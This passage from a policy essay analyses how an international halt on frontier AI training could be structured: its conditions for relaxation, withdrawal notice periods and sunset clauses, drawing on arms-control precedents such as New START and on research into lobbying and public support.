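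Finke uses the term relaxation condition for a stated test that loosens the limits once it is met. Under a cap on training computation, meeting the condition would raise the cap, probably in several steps, and a high enough cap would amount to ending the agreement. Finke judges possible conditions by four standards:

- **Accuracy:** meeting the condition should mean that the danger has really fallen, even if companies do everything they can to meet it and other people try to keep the halt going.
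- **Verifiability:** all members should be able to agree on whether someone has met it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a government should keep a plausible way out in case it changes its mind about the risk.
- **Precedent:** earlier treaties should have used something similar successfully.

These standards conflict. For example, everyone can verify that a date has passed, but its passing is not evidence of safety. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If that fear faded, governments would care more about sovereignty and could come to resent terms they had accepted in the first year.

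| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
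| Agree the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The "medium" accuracy rating for incidents seems too high. Finke points out that a period with few incidents under the limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and that someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents on purpose. Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition rated high for accuracy, but nobody yet knows how best to measure it.

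### Five years, two years and four months

Finke therefore recommends starting the halt first and agreeing on the conditions for relaxing it later. Finke's precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries promised to study the damage to the ozone layer before agreeing on any cuts. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI progresses much faster than ozone depletion, Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the terms for relaxing them.

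A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If members still couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events.

Finke calculates the four-month notice period but doesn't derive the five-year or two-year figures. The calculation assumes that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to respond when it finished. Finke argues for a first stage because members could see how the limits affected safety research before they wrote the conditions. Five years doesn't seem excessive, given that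 the ozone negotiators needed two years for an easier problem.

The weak point is disagreement among members. A government that had lost interest could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire, avoiding the blame for withdrawing. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the conditions instead, but that wouldn't help if the reluctant government were the United States or China. If the limits instead stayed in force until members agreed, a government that never wanted to lift them could keep them in place by rejecting every condition.

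Scher and colleagues accept that second risk. Their draft treaty has no end date, and its members would hold a review conference every three years but wouldn't have to renew the treaty. They list possible conditions for lifting the limits, including progress on alignment, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say a halt should last until there is "justified confidence" that advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe, even if that takes centuries.

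Those conditions leave future leaders a lot to argue about. Finke adds that few governments would want to create a global project more powerful than themselves, so requiring one before the halt can end could keep the halt in place long after the danger had passed.

The draft treaty makes it easier to tighten the restrictions. Its technical staff could change definitions and implementation methods without a formal amendment, unless the Executive Council vetoed the change. The council would begin with only the United States and China as members. EU governments have renewed their sanctions on Russia far more easily than they have tightened them, so provisions for tightening a halt may matter as much as the terms for ending it.

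### Open-ended, expiring or conditional

The table gives the likely effects of three designs.

| Design | Consent at the start | Lobbying | When few people are paying attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended halt | Slowest to negotiate | Spread over many years | The halt continues |
| Sunset clause with renewal votes | Easier for governments | Peaks before each vote | The halt ends unless someone organises a renewal |
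| Published relaxation conditions | May reassure people who fear a permanent halt | Aimed at whoever writes and judges the test | The halt continues until someone acts on the test |

The evidence on consent is strongest for governments. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) found that countries choose fixed terms more often when they are unsure how an agreement will turn out, as they would be with an agreement on AI.

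Legislators may also prefer temporary laws. Fagan and Bilgel studied 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007–2009 and found that 13% of those with a time limit passed, compared with 5% of permanent ones. Bills with time limits may have been easier to pass for other reasons, but the researchers still estimated, using a model, that adding a time limit raised a bill's chance of passing by about 60%.

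Sunset clauses, which set a law to expire unless some condition is met, don't seem to win over voters. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, asked 1,639 American adults to judge a proposed law on drug overdoses or on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some read about a permanent law, some about one that would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, and some about one that would expire unless a government department certified that it had worked. Neither kind of sunset raised support overall. Liberals became more willing to accept conservative laws with a sunset, but conservatives showed no similar shift towards liberal laws.

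The participants were online volunteers, more than three-quarters of them graduates, and neither law was meant to prevent a catastrophe. Still, the result suggests that an end date would help more in getting governments to join a halt than in winning public support for it.

Deadlines attract lobbyists. The campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness, in *Corporate Lobbying on Tax Extenders and the GE Loophole*, counted 1,359 people who lobbied Congress about a package of expiring tax breaks between January 2011 and September 2013. That was more than one in ten of Washington's registered lobbyists. Congress has often renewed such tax breaks well after they expired, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What are tax extenders?*

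Those companies were lobbying for renewal, whereas the richest lobby affected by an AI halt would want renewal to fail. The American ban on assault weapons is a closer comparison. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit, it lapsed in 2004, and efforts to bring it back have failed. Renewing an AI halt late would also do little good, because a dangerous model trained during the gap would still exist.

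Frequent votes add to the danger. If every renewal had a 95% chance of passing, a halt with a vote every five years would have a 77% chance of lasting thirty years, and one with a vote every year would have a 23% chance. This calculation exaggerates the difference, since less can change in one year than in five. Swiss lawmakers and EU governments have also shown that renewal can become routine. But Swiss farmers, unlike AI companies, had little to gain from ending their moratorium.

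Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, disputing the common argument that they make lawmakers look at the evidence again. Twelve American states abandoned their regular sunset reviews of public agencies, partly because of the cost, intense lobbying and low public participation.

An agreement could publish conditions for relaxing the halt instead of setting a fixed deadline, but someone would have to decide what happens when a developer passes the test for meeting them. Underhill and Ayres distinguish between rules that take effect automatically and rules that still need a vote. The whaling moratorium showed that a restriction may never be lifted if lifting it still requires a vote. An automatic increase in the computing limit would prevent that, but companies would have had years to learn how to pass the test, so each increase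 should be small.

### How three arms treaties ended

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to last until at least the end of 1936 and to continue after that until a member ended it. Any member could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest possible date.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date. Either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush ended the treaty by giving notice in December 2001, without the consent of Congress. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that he needed that consent, but a federal judge dismissed the case.

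New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons from 2011, had a ten-year term that the two governments could extend once, by up to five years. In late 2020 President Trump offered a short extension if Russia accepted a warhead freeze and new verification measures, but Russia refused. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Biden agreed to the full extension two weeks after taking office, two days before the treaty would have expired.

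Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 without withdrawing, and said it would not return until the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. An AI halt would be vulnerable to the same tactic, because members would have little reason to trust a government that turned inspectors away, even if it had not formally left.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits informally for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

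A month earlier, 87% of registered voters had told YouGov that the United States should accept the offer, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*. The group, which works to reduce nuclear risks, helped commission the poll and may have worded it favourably, but support was still far above a majority. That support made no difference, because the limits could lapse without anyone voting against them. This case is probably the best warning against giving an AI halt an expiry date.

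The two treaties with end dates each lasted about fifteen years, and the open-ended one, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, lasted thirty. Three treaties are too few to prove much, especially since the Cold War helped keep the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in force for most of that time.

### How much notice a country should give

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied 86 international agreements and found that notice periods for withdrawal tend to be longer where members have more reason to cheat. An AI halt would give its members strong reasons to cheat, yet Finke's four-month notice period is only at the 28th percentile of those agreements. Longer notice need not deter governments from signing. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) found that countries were more likely to sign environmental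 agreements with relatively long notice periods, though few environmental agreements have them.

Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, for almost the opposite reason. Finke wants members to be able to leave quickly enough to stay ahead of an outsider, while Scher and colleagues want everyone else to have time to make sure that the departing country can't build dangerous AI. That country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other members could still sabotage or attack its AI facilities if it started a dangerous project. A small country might comply, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China giving up its chips under an agreement it had just rejected.

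A long notice period can also protect a halt from a single election. Under Finke's terms, an American president who took office on 20 January could withdraw by 20 May. Leaving the Paris climate agreement took much longer at first, because countries could not give notice for the first three years and then had to wait another year. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election he lost. Biden rejoined, and the country was out for only 107 days (Huikuri 2023). When Trump withdrew again in 2025, the three-year bar had passed, so he had to wait only a year.

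An AI agreement could require more than four years' notice to withdraw throughout its life, so that any American withdrawal would have to survive a presidential election. This would work well against a leader who was bored with the halt or wanted to please investors, but it would do little to restrain one who believed a rival was secretly building superintelligence. Such a leader might break the agreement rather than wait. Finke, writing about sovereignty, similarly warns that countries with too little freedom to leave are more likely to cheat.

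### Measures that might keep people on side

Of these terms, allowing narrow AI has the best evidence that it would help support last. Most of the long-lived bans described earlier left people with a good substitute, while Prohibition lost moderate supporters partly because it banned beer and wine too. Scher and colleagues would exempt research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, new materials and climate modelling, as long as it didn't advance general capabilities. Barnett and Scher expect the list of permitted uses to grow as researchers understand AI better. Patients might then get new treatments during the halt, which would weaken one of the strongest arguments for ending it. However, companies might stretch the exemptions to cover much of what the halt was supposed to stop.

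There is some precedent for compensation, but little evidence that it sustains public support. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills to other countries. Doing the same for AI researchers would be affordable, since paying 10,000 of them $1 million each would cost $10 billion a year, far less than the industry spends on infrastructure. Investors would lose far more than governments could repay, and voters would probably resent any attempt to repay them.

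Visible safety research would at least show people what the halt was for, but there is little evidence that it would keep them supportive. In Underhill and Ayres's experiment, a law that depended on an official finding that it worked was no more popular than one with a plain expiry date. Research may help more with ending a halt at the right time than with keeping it popular.

There is slightly better evidence that regular public reports on AI risk would help maintain support. Dutch approval of COVID-19 rules and American purchases of flood insurance both rose when the danger was more visible. But those people were reacting to real harm, and an annual report that nothing terrible had happened might get no news coverage. Existing AI systems would supply some material for the reports. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

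Under the draft treaty, the technical body would test new models trained within the limits, but it could publish detailed results only if its director thought that doing so might be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. That is too restrictive if the public is to keep supporting the halt. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes regular, detailed reports even though it also has to protect confidential information. The reports on AI should be written by people whose jobs don't depend on the halt, or voters will reasonably suspect the writers of exaggerating.

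### Whether it is fair to bind later majorities

Many terms that would help a halt survive would do so by giving later voters less say. Someone born in 2030 might spend her whole working life under a rule she never voted for and that most of her contemporaries wanted to end. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. Alexander Hamilton favoured sunset clauses because they would bring laws back to the public's attention.

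Supporters of a halt can reply that building superintelligence would bind later generations far more tightly, because a majority in 2050 could still lift a halt but couldn't undo an extinction. Scher and colleagues add that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. Democracies also routinely bind later majorities through constitutions, and the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have defended letting ordinary legislatures do it too.

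The point about extinction is a strong reason to prevent a hasty repeal, but a much weaker reason to overrule a majority that has studied the evidence for years and no longer believes in the danger. Almost any group that feared a catastrophe could use the same argument to make its preferred law permanent. The 2025 statement on superintelligence is similarly one-sided, because it calls for strong public support to lift the prohibition but not to keep it.

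A fairer approach would be to slow later majorities down without blocking them. Sweden changes its constitution by passing the same amendment twice, with a general election in between. A country could require the same process for withdrawing from an AI halt, so that no leader could withdraw alone. Voters who were briefly angry about a recession would have time to reconsider, but a majority that lasted through an election could still withdraw, even if it were wrong about the danger.
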